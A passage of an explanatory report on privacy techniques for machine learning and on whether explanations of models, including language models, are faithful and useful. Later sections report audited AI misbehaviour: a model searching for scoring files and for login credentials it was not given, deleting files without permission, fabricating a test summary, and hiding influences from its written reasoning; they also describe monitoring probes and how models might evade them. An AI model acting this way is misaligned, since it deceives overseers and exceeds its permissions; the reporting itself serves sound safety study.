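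*Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that the Bureau's leaders reject the most pessimistic forecasts and said in August that they were not discontinuing any data products. The damage so far is mostly delay. The Bureau released the first 2025 results of the American Community Survey at the end of October, six weeks late, and had set no date for the next batch, which normally appears in December. Another administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census, but the Bureau has to design its tables before then.

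### Errors in the code

A published ε applies to the method as designed, and a bug in the software can make the true privacy loss much larger. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open-source differential privacy libraries.

The usual kind of audit runs a program many times on two datasets that differ by one record and checks whether an attacker can tell the outputs apart better than ε allows. For a complicated program this can take a huge number of runs, and it doesn't show where the fault lies. Cebere and colleagues looked inside the program instead:

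1. Run the program on one dataset and record every noisy result it produces, along with the state of its random-number generator.
2. Run it on a dataset with one record added, removed or replaced, but make each noise-adding step return the result recorded in the first run.
3. Compare the two runs. Only the exact values that enter the noise-adding steps should differ, and by no more than the program assumes.

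In one demonstration, a program counts records, doubles the count and adds enough noise to hide a change of 1. One extra record changes the doubled count by 2, so the noise is half what it should be and the true ε is twice the stated one. Comparing runs with and without the extra record reveals the error immediately.

The paper reports 13 privacy violations. Its summary table marks 12 faults, spread over eight of the 12 libraries, and one of those made the privacy accounting too cautious, which wastes accuracy but leaks nothing. The others differed widely in seriousness:

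- SmartNoise SDK limited extreme values in the data, as it should, but then computed its result from the original, unlimited values. One very rich customer could shift the result by far more than the noise could hide.
- Diffprivlib, in its linear regression, calculated part of the noise from the lower end of an input's range and ignored the upper end. For an input that runs from 0 to 100, that part of the noise would be zero.
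- Synthcity, which generates artificial data, could also switch its noise off completely under one setting.
- MOSTLY AI's data generator sometimes ran two private steps on the same column and counted the cost of only one, so the true ε was double the reported figure.
- Opacus, a library for private training, used the exact number of training records in a calculation that should not have depended on it. The leak matters mainly for small datasets. Someone had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier.

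The team found no violations in the parts of OpenDP, PipelineDP and Google's libraries that it tested. This does not prove that those parts are free of violations, because the tests cover only certain datasets and code paths. The team stopped examining each method once it found a bug, so its count of faults is a minimum. It told the maintainers before publication and gave them 60 days to fix the problems.

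The team tested libraries, so the results don't show that any product on sale has leaked anyone's data, and many products may never use the faulty functions. But the errors were ordinary programming mistakes in widely used code, and customers could not have detected most of them by reading the published ε. Cebere and colleagues recommend systems such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics, which let developers build only from approved parts. Moving an existing product to such a system can mean rewriting much of it.

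### Training on data that stays on the phone

Federated learning deals with a different worry, that a company might collect everyone's data in one place. Many phones train the model on their own data, and a server averages the updates they send back.

Those updates can reveal the data used to compute them. A simple version of the loan model predicts a probability of repayment p, and y is 1 if the customer repaid and 0 if she did not. The gradient for each input's weight is (p − y) × the input, and the gradient for the model's constant term is p − y. If a bank sends the gradients for a single customer, with −0.8 for income and −0.4 for the constant term, the server can divide the first by the second to get 2. Her income was therefore two standard deviations above average. The server can recover every other input in the same way. Neural networks are harder to reverse, but Zhu, Liu and Han showed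 in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) that an attacker could reconstruct training images and text from their gradients.

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates and gives the server only their sum. Suppose three hospitals have updates of 5, 8 and 2. Each pair agrees on a secret number, called a mask, which the first hospital in the pair adds to its update and the second subtracts. If the masks are 40 for the first and second hospitals, −13 for the first and third, and 27 for the second and third, the hospitals send 32, −5 and −12. The masks cancel in the sum, so the server gets the correct total of 15. Real systems use much larger random masks and modular arithmetic, in which sums wrap around at a fixed limit, so that a masked update looks completely random. They also need a way to remove the leftover masks when a phone loses its connection halfway through.

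The sum can still reveal an individual participant's update. If two of the three hospitals share their updates with the server, the server can subtract them from the sum to obtain the third. A dishonest server could also invent most of the participants and subtract their updates. A developer who also wants to limit what the finished model memorises has to add differential privacy.

Google's Gboard keyboard is the most mature example. Google began testing federated learning on it in 2017, and Annamalai and colleagues list its next-word models among the best-known uses of differential privacy. In 2023 Google researchers reported more than twenty Gboard language models trained with both methods, and said that all future neural language models for the keyboard would need a differential-privacy guarantee. They gave the strength as ρ, another measure of privacy loss, with values between 0.2 and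 2. The standard conversion is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

With δ at 10⁻¹⁰, this gives an ε of roughly 4.5 to 15.6. The privacy unit is all the data a model trains on from one device, which is much broader than VaultGemma's unit of 1,024 tokens. Only two of the models also used secure aggregation, so users of the others had to trust Google not to inspect their updates on its servers.

Gboard is unusually well suited to federated learning because Google controls the software on millions of similar phones, and a poor typing suggestion does little harm. Hospitals are a harder setting because they store records in different formats, need legal agreements with one another and have to maintain the software themselves. *Federated machine learning in healthcare*, a 2024 review by Teo, Jin and colleagues, found that only 5.2% of the 612 papers it covered (about 32) described a real-life application.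 Most of the others were proofs of concept, often run on data that the researchers already had in one place.

### Hiding data from the computer's owner

A phone can't run the largest language models, so the user's request has to go to a server. Confidential computing protects the request there by keeping the program's memory encrypted and decrypting it only inside the processor, so the cloud company's staff and its other software see only encrypted data. Before sending the request, the user's device asks for an attestation, a statement signed by the chip that identifies the software the server is running. The device can refuse to send the request if that software isn't on an approved list.

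The user still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the approved software, which has access to the full request. A 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chips, by a team that included a seller of confidential computing, found that confidential computing slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%. The slowdown was almost zero for large models, because most of the delay came from moving data in and out of the chip.

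Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, applies similar ideas to servers with Apple's own chips. An iPhone encrypts its request so that only servers running publicly logged software can read it. The servers delete the data after answering, and Apple has left out the tools that administrators normally use to look inside a running machine. Researchers can inspect the software images. Google announced a comparable service for its Gemini models, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Both companies promise that even their own staff can't read a request. Published ε values don't measure this protection.

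Researchers showed in 2025 that hardware privacy protections can fail when an attacker has physical access to the machine. Two attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, used a cheap device placed between the processor and its memory. The memory encryption on the Intel systems they attacked always turned the same value at the same address into the same scrambled text. By watching for repeats, the WireTap team worked out the secret key with which the chip signs its attestations. Anyone with that key can pass off an unprotected server as a protected one. A third attack, TEE.fail, extended the approach to newer memory and to Intel, AMD and Nvidia products, with equipment costing less than $1,000.

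Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to withstand such physical attacks. That is consistent with their documentation, but many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the cloud company, whose staff have physical access to the machines. The attacks did not target Apple's or Google's services, but they show that the guarantee still depends on locks, cameras and staff checks at the data centre.

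With homomorphic encryption, a user doesn't have to trust the machine that processes her data to keep it private. She encrypts the data, the server computes on the encrypted numbers, and only she can decrypt the answer. For instance, she could send an encrypted income of 2 and an encrypted debt of 1 to a server whose model has weights of 3 and −4. The server multiplies and adds the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted score of 2, but it can't read the inputs or the score. The encryption alone doesn't prove that the server used the right model, so a dishonest operator could return a wrong answer.

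Computing on encrypted numbers is slow. Each encrypted number contains a small random error, which the scheme needs for security and which grows with every multiplication. A neural network needs many multiplications, so the server must repeatedly run a slow procedure that shrinks the error before it ruins the result. *THOR*, a system published in 2024, took about ten minutes on one graphics processor to run BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, on a text of 128 tokens. Without encryption this takes a few hundredths of a second at most, so encryption made it more than 10,000 times slower.

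Special hardware is closing part of the gap. In early 2026 Intel demonstrated a publicly funded chip that it said could run some encrypted operations up to about 5,000 times as fast as one of its server processors. The chip's advantage over graphics processors would be smaller, because they already do this work much faster than server processors. For now, companies use homomorphic encryption for small jobs. Since 2024 iPhones have been able to use it to check an unknown caller's number against a company's database, or match a landmark in a photograph, without revealing the number or the picture to the server.

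### Why confidential hardware spread faster

The three largest cloud companies all sell confidential computing, while published uses of differential privacy number in the dozens and few involve training a model. These figures aren't strictly comparable, since a service on sale may have few customers and private training may go unreported. Still, a company that wants to protect a language model's users can rent confidential computing hardware today, but no strong model trained with differential privacy is for sale.

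Confidential hardware is easier to adopt than differential privacy, most obviously because it sacrifices less performance. A model running on it gives the same answers as before, a few percent more slowly, and existing programs often need little change. VaultGemma shows how much ability a model can lose when its developers train it with noise. The hardware also requires fewer judgments from the people who install it, since an attestation either passes or fails. A team that adopts differential privacy has to choose a privacy unit and an ε, defend both choices to managers and lawyers, and may face criticism of them afterwards.

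Confidential computing and differential privacy also benefit different people. A hospital will pay to rent a confidential server because it protects the hospital's own files from the cloud company, whereas differential privacy mainly benefits the people in the training data.

Confidential hardware doesn't limit what the finished model reveals, so the noise is still needed. Google has begun to combine the two for Gboard by adding up data from phones inside confidential hardware and applying differential privacy before any result leaves it. Outsiders can then use attestation to check that the server runs the program that adds the noise, which they can't confirm from a published ε alone.

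## Whether explanations describe what the model does

An attestation can prove which program handled a customer's data, but not why the program gave its answer. Companies rely mostly on post-hoc explanations for that, and since 2018 researchers have found that several popular kinds can look convincing while describing the model inaccurately. Better practice now avoids some of these faults. Explanations of language models are harder to check, because nobody can directly read the rule the model follows and researchers have no known right answer for comparison.

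### Dividing the credit for a score

The hypothetical bank's model uses two features, or inputs: a steady job (A) and a clean payment record (B). An applicant with neither scores 0.2, one with only A scores 0.5, one with only B scores 0.3, and one with both scores 0.8. Suppose an applicant has both, and the bank wants to tell her how much of her score came from her job.

The answer depends on which feature the bank adds first. Adding the job first raises the score from 0.2 to 0.5, a gain of 0.3, while adding it second raises the score from 0.3 to 0.8, a gain of 0.5. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, is a feature's average gain over all possible orders. The job receives 0.4. The payment record adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so it receives 0.2. The two values add up to the whole rise from 0.2 to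 0.8.

For n features, the value of feature i is

φ(i) = the sum, over every set S of features that leaves out i, of [|S|! × (n − 1 − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when only those features are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Twenty features form more than a million sets, so calculating Shapley values exactly soon becomes impractical for most models. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, now a standard tool for estimating them. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), the general version of SHAP saves time by assuming that the features are independent and the model is linear. A later version, Tree SHAP, uses the structure of decision trees.

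Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up the contributions of its features, only one has a certain set of desirable properties. The proof applies only after someone has decided what it means for a feature to be absent, so it does not show that each prediction has one correct explanation.

### What "without" means

A model can't run with a blank input, so the software has to fill in a substitute, called a baseline. The calculation above compared the applicant with someone who had no steady job and a poor payment record. Suppose the bank instead compares her with a typical customer, who has a steady job but has missed some payments. Both have steady jobs, so her job now receives 0 and her payment record receives 0.3, the whole difference between 0.5 and 0.8. The main reason reported for her score has changed, even though the model and her application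 are the same.

Many SHAP users average over a set of baselines, as *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) explains. If half the customers in that set resemble the first baseline and half the second, SHAP assigns 0.2 to the job and 0.25 to the payment record. None of these answers is wrong, because each comes from a different comparison. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, so choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the result.

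Related features can also make explanations misleading. If the software draws each missing value at random from other customers, it may produce a 19-year-old with a 30-year credit history, and the model's score for such a person means little. A conditional baseline avoids this by drawing only values that fit the rest of the application, but it can give credit to a feature the model ignores. If postcode predicted income perfectly and the model used only income, knowing either would be enough to determine the score, so each would receive half the credit. The bank might then tell an applicant that her postcode counted against her when it had no effect.

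*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends random draws for explaining the model and conditional draws for explaining the wider system that the data describe. It also chooses comparison cases based on the outcome the person expected. A refused applicant usually wants to know why the bank did not approve her, so approved applicants are a sensible comparison.

The result also depends on which output the bank explains. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that explaining a decision instead of the probability behind it can change which feature is most important and can even reverse the sign of a feature's effect. If the bank approves only those of the four scores that are above 0.6, an applicant needs both features to succeed, and each feature receives half the credit for the approval. If the threshold is 0.4, the job receives all the credit. A letter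 that cites "SHAP values" is therefore incomplete unless the bank also states the baseline and the output.

LIME, another common method, explains a single prediction with a linear formula. It makes many altered copies of an application, runs the model on them, and fits the formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. They describe the model well only if it behaves roughly linearly near the original application, and the user has to choose how close a copy must be to count as near.

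Counterfactual explanations need no baseline. Under the 0.6 threshold, the bank can truthfully tell an applicant with a clean record but no steady job that a steady job would get her the loan. However, such a statement describes only one way to get approved, and it may stop being true when the bank retrains the model.

### Three tests that damaged confidence

A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested such maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that describes the network ought to change. For the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, the gradient explanation is the pair of weights, so it changes when they do.

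Some maps barely changed, and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that produced them. These maps behaved somewhat like edge detectors. An edge detector would trace a bird's outline without any network, so a map that traces the outline does not show that the network recognised the bird.

Later work narrowed the finding. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every tested method that left the gradients unmodified produced different maps when the weights were randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result also depends on the images. If a photograph contains a single object, maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. When the researchers used images with several objects,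 only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the check.

A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful. Passing is also weak evidence, since a map of meaningless noise would pass if the noise changed with the weights. The test is still a quick way to catch bad methods, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used it to check a new classifier design.

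A second problem is that explanation methods can contradict one another. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists, 84% of whom had met conflicting explanations of the same prediction in their daily work. Some conflicts are harmless, because methods with different baselines measure different things. But a data scientist who doesn't know this has no good reason to prefer either explanation, and may choose the one that suits her. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

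*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest company could use these explanation tools to hide discrimination. Both tools run the model on altered inputs, many of which don't resemble any real person. A company could therefore build a model that discriminates by race on real applications but applies a harmless rule when an input looks artificial. The explanation would then describe the harmless rule.

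*SHLIME* (2025) proposes one defence against this deception. Using more realistic altered inputs also makes the deception harder, because the model is less able to distinguish them from real ones, but it brings back the problem of crediting features the model ignores. An auditor with access to the bank's system can run a simpler check by changing only the recorded race in real applications and seeing whether the decisions change. This won't catch a model that infers race from other details, so she would also have to compare outcomes between groups.

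These remedies most help careful users, who can avoid the worst errors by stating the baseline, using realistic substitutes and testing the explanation by changing inputs. The software can't make those choices for them, and the 2026 survey of explanation papers suggests that researchers seldom define what a good explanation should achieve.

### Choosing a model that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that institutions should stop trying to fix this problem and use interpretable models instead. An explanation that matched a complex model in every case would be as complex as the model, so a simpler one must be wrong in some cases. If it matches the bank's model for 90% of applicants, one in ten receives a false account of the bank's decision and can't tell that it is false.

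Interpretable models often lose little or no accuracy on tabular data, although lower accuracy is the usual objection to them. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, with a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions. The formula was right about 67% of the time and COMPAS about 65%.

Rich Caruana and colleagues had found something similar in 2015 with records of pneumonia patients. Their model added up one curve for each input and a few for pairs of inputs, so doctors could inspect every part. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked the patient who died as higher risk about 86% of the time, compared with 85% for a large collection of decision trees. The curves also showed that the model treated asthma as lowering the risk of death, a dangerous error that probably arose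 because hospitals had given asthma patients more intensive care. Doctors could see and remove this error, which might have gone unnoticed in a more complex model.

Both cases favour simple models. Reoffending is hard to predict from any data, so a complex model can add little accuracy. On larger tables where many inputs interact, boosted decision trees are often slightly more accurate, and a bank that makes millions of loans may care about half a percentage point. But *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, argues that most people never try to build an interpretable model. It is reasonable to expect the bank to try. It can fit a scorecard and a complex model to the same records, measure the difference, and decide whether the extra accuracy is worth giving up a rule that applicants can read.

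The argument is much less useful for language tasks, because nobody knows how to build an interpretable model that can read a letter, write a reply and fix a program as well as a language model does. The bank can limit the problem by using a language model to copy the income from a payslip and a scorecard to make the decision. An employee can then check the copied figure against the payslip. This works when a scorecard can make the final decision, but most uses of language models don't end in a decision of that kind.

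### Reading the numbers inside

A language model turns each token of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. Researchers try to find out what information these numbers carry.

A linear probe is used to detect one chosen property in a model's activations, such as whether a user is asking for help with a crime. Researchers run the model on prompts labelled harmful or harmless and record the activations at one layer. They then fit a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. The probe is a small linear model much like the bank's loan model, except that its inputs are another model's activations.

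A sparse autoencoder rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a very large collection, without needing labels or a property chosen in advance. It is trained to rebuild the original numbers accurately from these combinations. One autoencoder might have 131,000 features, with only a small fraction active on any token. Researchers name a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most. If these passages are all about fraud, they may call it a fraud feature. Researchers hoped the features would match the concepts the model uses.

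In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results on detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. The test prompts included harmful requests disguised in new ways and harmless ones that only looked harmful, such as a request to find synonyms for the words in a dangerous question.

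Given one harmful and one harmless prompt from the new sources, the linear probe ranked the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features fit them but did worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe that used the autoencoder's reconstructed activations also did worse than one that used the originals, so the autoencoder had lost some relevant information.

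The features did help the team find one flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the two groups seemed to respond to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected the data before training the final probe, which might otherwise have learned the same useless clue. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar insights from simpler methods.

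Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of fundamental work on autoencoders and suggested that their field had invested too much in it, but they did not conclude that the method was useless. "Harmful intent" may not be a single concept inside the model, and if it isn't, even a perfect autoencoder would have no single feature for it. The experiment also tested whether a detector built from a few named concepts works better on new data, and a negative result doesn't show that the concepts are false.

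*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features, because real models come with no list of true features to check against. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that matter, but this result gives little reason to trust the features that autoencoders report in real models.

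### Probes in products, features in audits

Google has since begun using probes to detect misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks, in public versions of Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the work behind these probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Checking every prompt with a second language model might double the cost if that model were as capable as Gemini, whereas a probe reuses numbers that Gemini has already computed. In the team's tests, the best probes did about as well as a language model used as a monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

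Averaging a probe's scores across all tokens worked poorly on long documents. Suppose a probe gives ten tokens of a harmful request a score of 10 and all other tokens a score of 0. The average is 5 in a prompt of 20 tokens but only 0.01 in a document of 10,000. Kramár and colleagues' new designs instead use the highest score, or the highest average within a short stretch of text. Their best system uses the probe for clear cases and sends the rest to a language model. It needed the language model for only 8% of prompts and made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the error estimates were imprecise. The researchers report that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

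Anthropic has tested a similar combination. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the errors of a probe on Claude Sonnet 4's activations and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers. This matters because a second monitor adds most when it catches what the first one misses.

Probes are the clearest case of interpretability research reaching a mass-market product, but they explain very little. A prompt gets a high score when its activations resemble those of harmful prompts, whether or not the model uses this information when it writes its answer.

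Researchers can test whether a feature affects behaviour by strengthening or weakening it and running the model again, which they call steering. Anthropic did this while auditing Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in April 2026. It had used autoencoder features to flag training transcripts for review, including one in which a "strategic manipulation" feature became active as the model searched for files on how its task would be scored. In another session, a feature named "unsafe and risky code" was active while the model searched for login credentials it had not been given. Weakening this feature made the credential search less common, as expected, but so did strengthening it, because the model refused to continue more often. A feature's name can therefore be a fair summary of the text that activates it but a poor guide to how the feature affects behaviour.

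Autoencoder features also take skill to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a newer tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) set out the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model turns the activations into a description, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from it. A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activations, but not that each sentence is true, because two models trained together could come to rely on wording that means something different to a human reader.

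In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a Claude-based investigator used this tool to look for places where a model's internal state differed from its written output. In one session, an early version of Mythos 5.1, which had no means of running code, rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version "wins decisively" in its test runs. The tool described the passage as a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". The model's inability to run code independently confirms this description. Most of the tool's other readings, such as those suggesting that the model took a conversation for a test, have no comparable check.

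The examples came mainly from transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, so they can't show how often such differences occur. Anthropic concluded that none of them indicated a significant misalignment concern. The company was also auditing its own model, and outsiders can't repeat the audit without access to the activations.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is the easiest explanation for most people to read. The model generates this text itself, so it may leave out something that influenced the answer.

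Researchers test the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning by interfering with it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If a serious mistake in the middle doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. Another test adds a hint, such as a user's suggested answer, to a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to that answer, the hint influenced it, and researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions this.

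A model's explanation often doesn't describe what the model does. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, two leading reasoning models acknowledged the hints they had used well under half the time. One study reviewed in *Lie to Me* found that models trained to reason at length do better than those without such training, but it used only one kind of hint and one set of questions. Other work in the review found that faithfulness varies with the model and the task, so a single percentage for "reasoning models" would be misleading.

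Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, test for something less than full faithfulness. They measure whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored highly on difficult problems. This is compatible with the poor results on hints, because a model may have to write out the steps of a hard calculation to get it right but can follow a hint without mentioning it. The team scored the reasoning with a language model, and they say their method can't replace stress tests for models that might evade oversight.

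Written reasoning does affect what models do. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview generally took destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, less often when it reasoned first. But in some flagged transcripts of Mythos 5.1, the model reasoned at length about a harmful action that, according to the internal readings, it had already settled on. The text may not show whether the reasoning influenced the decision or came after it.

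A model's written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that some kinds of training could make this reasoning less informative, and that models that reason in internal numbers instead of words would leave less to read. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

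The bank needs more than a plausible explanation to justify a refusal. If its assistant cites an applicant's debts, staff can rerun the application with lower debts, or with the same debts and a different name or postcode. Because a language model's answers vary, they would need to run each version many times and compare the refusal rates. If a new name lowers the rate, the written reason left something out, although the test can't detect the influence of details that nobody thought to vary.

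## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. To test this, researchers show one group a model's prediction with an explanation and another group the prediction alone, then compare their decisions. A comparison with people who have no model proves little about the explanation, because an accurate prediction improves many decisions by itself. An explanation should help most when the model is wrong, since the reader then has to notice the mistake and overrule it.

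### Agreeing more, right or wrong

Suppose a loan officer at the hypothetical bank uses a model that is right about 80% of applicants. When she sees only its predictions, she accepts 85% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Adding explanations makes the predictions more persuasive, and she accepts 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. She decides correctly in 80% of cases either way, but with explanations she catches only 40% of the model's mistakes instead of 60%.

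In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people recruited online, about 100 per group, to judge whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative. People working alone were right 82% of the time, and the model was right 84% of the time. People who saw the model's prediction and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When the software also highlighted the words that had most influenced the model, they were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant change.

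Explanations also did not significantly help on book reviews or on questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the model's answer made people less accurate when that answer was wrong. Highlights chosen by a person worked no better than automatic ones. Participants earned money for every correct answer, which gave them a reason to try. On the reviews they also got a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the model.

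Explanations written by language models seem to have a similar effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), they made people rely on the model more, but much of the increase was in cases where the model was wrong, and the accuracy of people's decisions did not meaningfully change. The analysis was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

An experiment can't show whether explanations lead people to accept wrong advice unless some of the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but all the advice it tested was correct, so anything that made the advice more persuasive would have raised accuracy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses a better design, in which participants see the prediction and the explanation at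 separate stages. It recommends measuring how often people recover from errors as well as how much they trust the model.

### Doctors and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 US hospital clinicians. The clinicians read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with predictions from a standard model, and others with predictions from a model that was deliberately biased, for example to overdiagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. A randomly chosen 226 of the clinicians also saw heat maps that marked the parts of the chest X-ray behind each prediction.

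Without a model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points on its own and by 9.1 points with heat maps. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. The heat maps may have reduced the harm slightly, but most of it remained, even though they visibly marked irrelevant features. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80.

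Explanations also helped neurosurgeons little. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They got 82.5% right alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant and might have come from looking at the scan again.

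Explanations have improved some experts' decisions. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) cites two experiments that Senoner and colleagues published in 2024. Adding a heat map to the model's prediction made factory workers 7.7 percentage points more accurate at spotting faulty products and radiologists 4.7 points more accurate at finding lung lesions. In both tasks the heat map showed experts where to look, and they could judge for themselves whether anything was wrong there. A loan officer who sees a chart showing that income lowered an applicant's score has nothing comparable to check.

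Written reasoning may also help doctors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Truss and colleagues divided 101 physicians into four groups, which received either no help or a language model's standard answer, list of possible diagnoses or step-by-step reasoning. They report that the reasoning led to better diagnoses than the standard answer, but with only 23 to 30 physicians in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

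### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles, is the most useful summary of these experiments. All the studies used tasks with right and wrong answers. People who had a model and an explanation outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people with the model alone by only 0.09. If people's accuracy on a task had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, adding explanations to the model would raise accuracy by about 0.9 points.

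Even that average may overstate the benefit. The added benefit was 0.28 standard deviations in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Haag measured overall accuracy, so the average doesn't show whether people caught more or fewer of the models' mistakes.

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) think most experiments give people no chance to find out when the model is reliable. They re-analysed 74 studies, in which a typical participant made about 30 decisions and got no feedback on which were right. They compared how well a person and a model did together with how well the better of the two did alone. The pair did 0.31 standard deviations worse in studies with explanations but no feedback, and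 0.3 better in studies with both, although the range of uncertainty for the second figure includes zero.

None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so those that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether they were right, yet adding explanations to the model's confidence score did not improve their decisions. If feedback is necessary, it will be easier to get in some professions than in others. A radiologist may see a biopsy result within days, but a loan officer waits months or years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

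There are still few field studies of how explanations affect daily work. The review of medical imaging rated only eight papers (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, and some of those were surveys or experiments.

### Satisfied readers, mistaken readers

Many researchers ask people whether they liked or understood an explanation instead of measuring what they did with it. Truss and colleagues added text from a language model to charts that explained other models' predictions. With the added text, the 128 participants rated their understanding 0.35 points higher and their trust 0.26 points higher on five-point scales. The experiment didn't test whether they understood the model better or made better decisions.

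People can rate empty explanations as highly as useful ones. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught chess tactics with a program that recommended moves. One group saw useful reasons for the moves, such as that a pawn attacked the king and a rook at once. A second group saw empty reasons, such as that the move was the most advantageous, and a third saw none. The groups' satisfaction did not differ significantly. On test puzzles without the program's help, the group that had seen useful reasons did significantly better than the group that had seen empty ones, but not significantly better than the group that had seen none.

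The experiment shows that a satisfaction survey can miss a difference in what people learn. It doesn't support the broader claim in the paper's abstract that most explanations raise satisfaction whatever their quality, because people who had no explanations were just as satisfied.

Readers also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) showed 316 people explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Some of the questions they were asked couldn't be answered from the explanation, so the correct response was "cannot tell". People recognised this for only 28.7% of such questions when they saw a chart of each feature's contribution, and for 16.4% when they saw a chart of how the score would change as one feature varied.

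Interviews with nine other people showed how the mistakes arise. Several assumed that if a feature had lowered the score, the applicant should increase that feature's value. A contribution chart doesn't show which way a feature should change, so an applicant whose number of credit cards counted against her can't tell from the chart whether to open another or close one.

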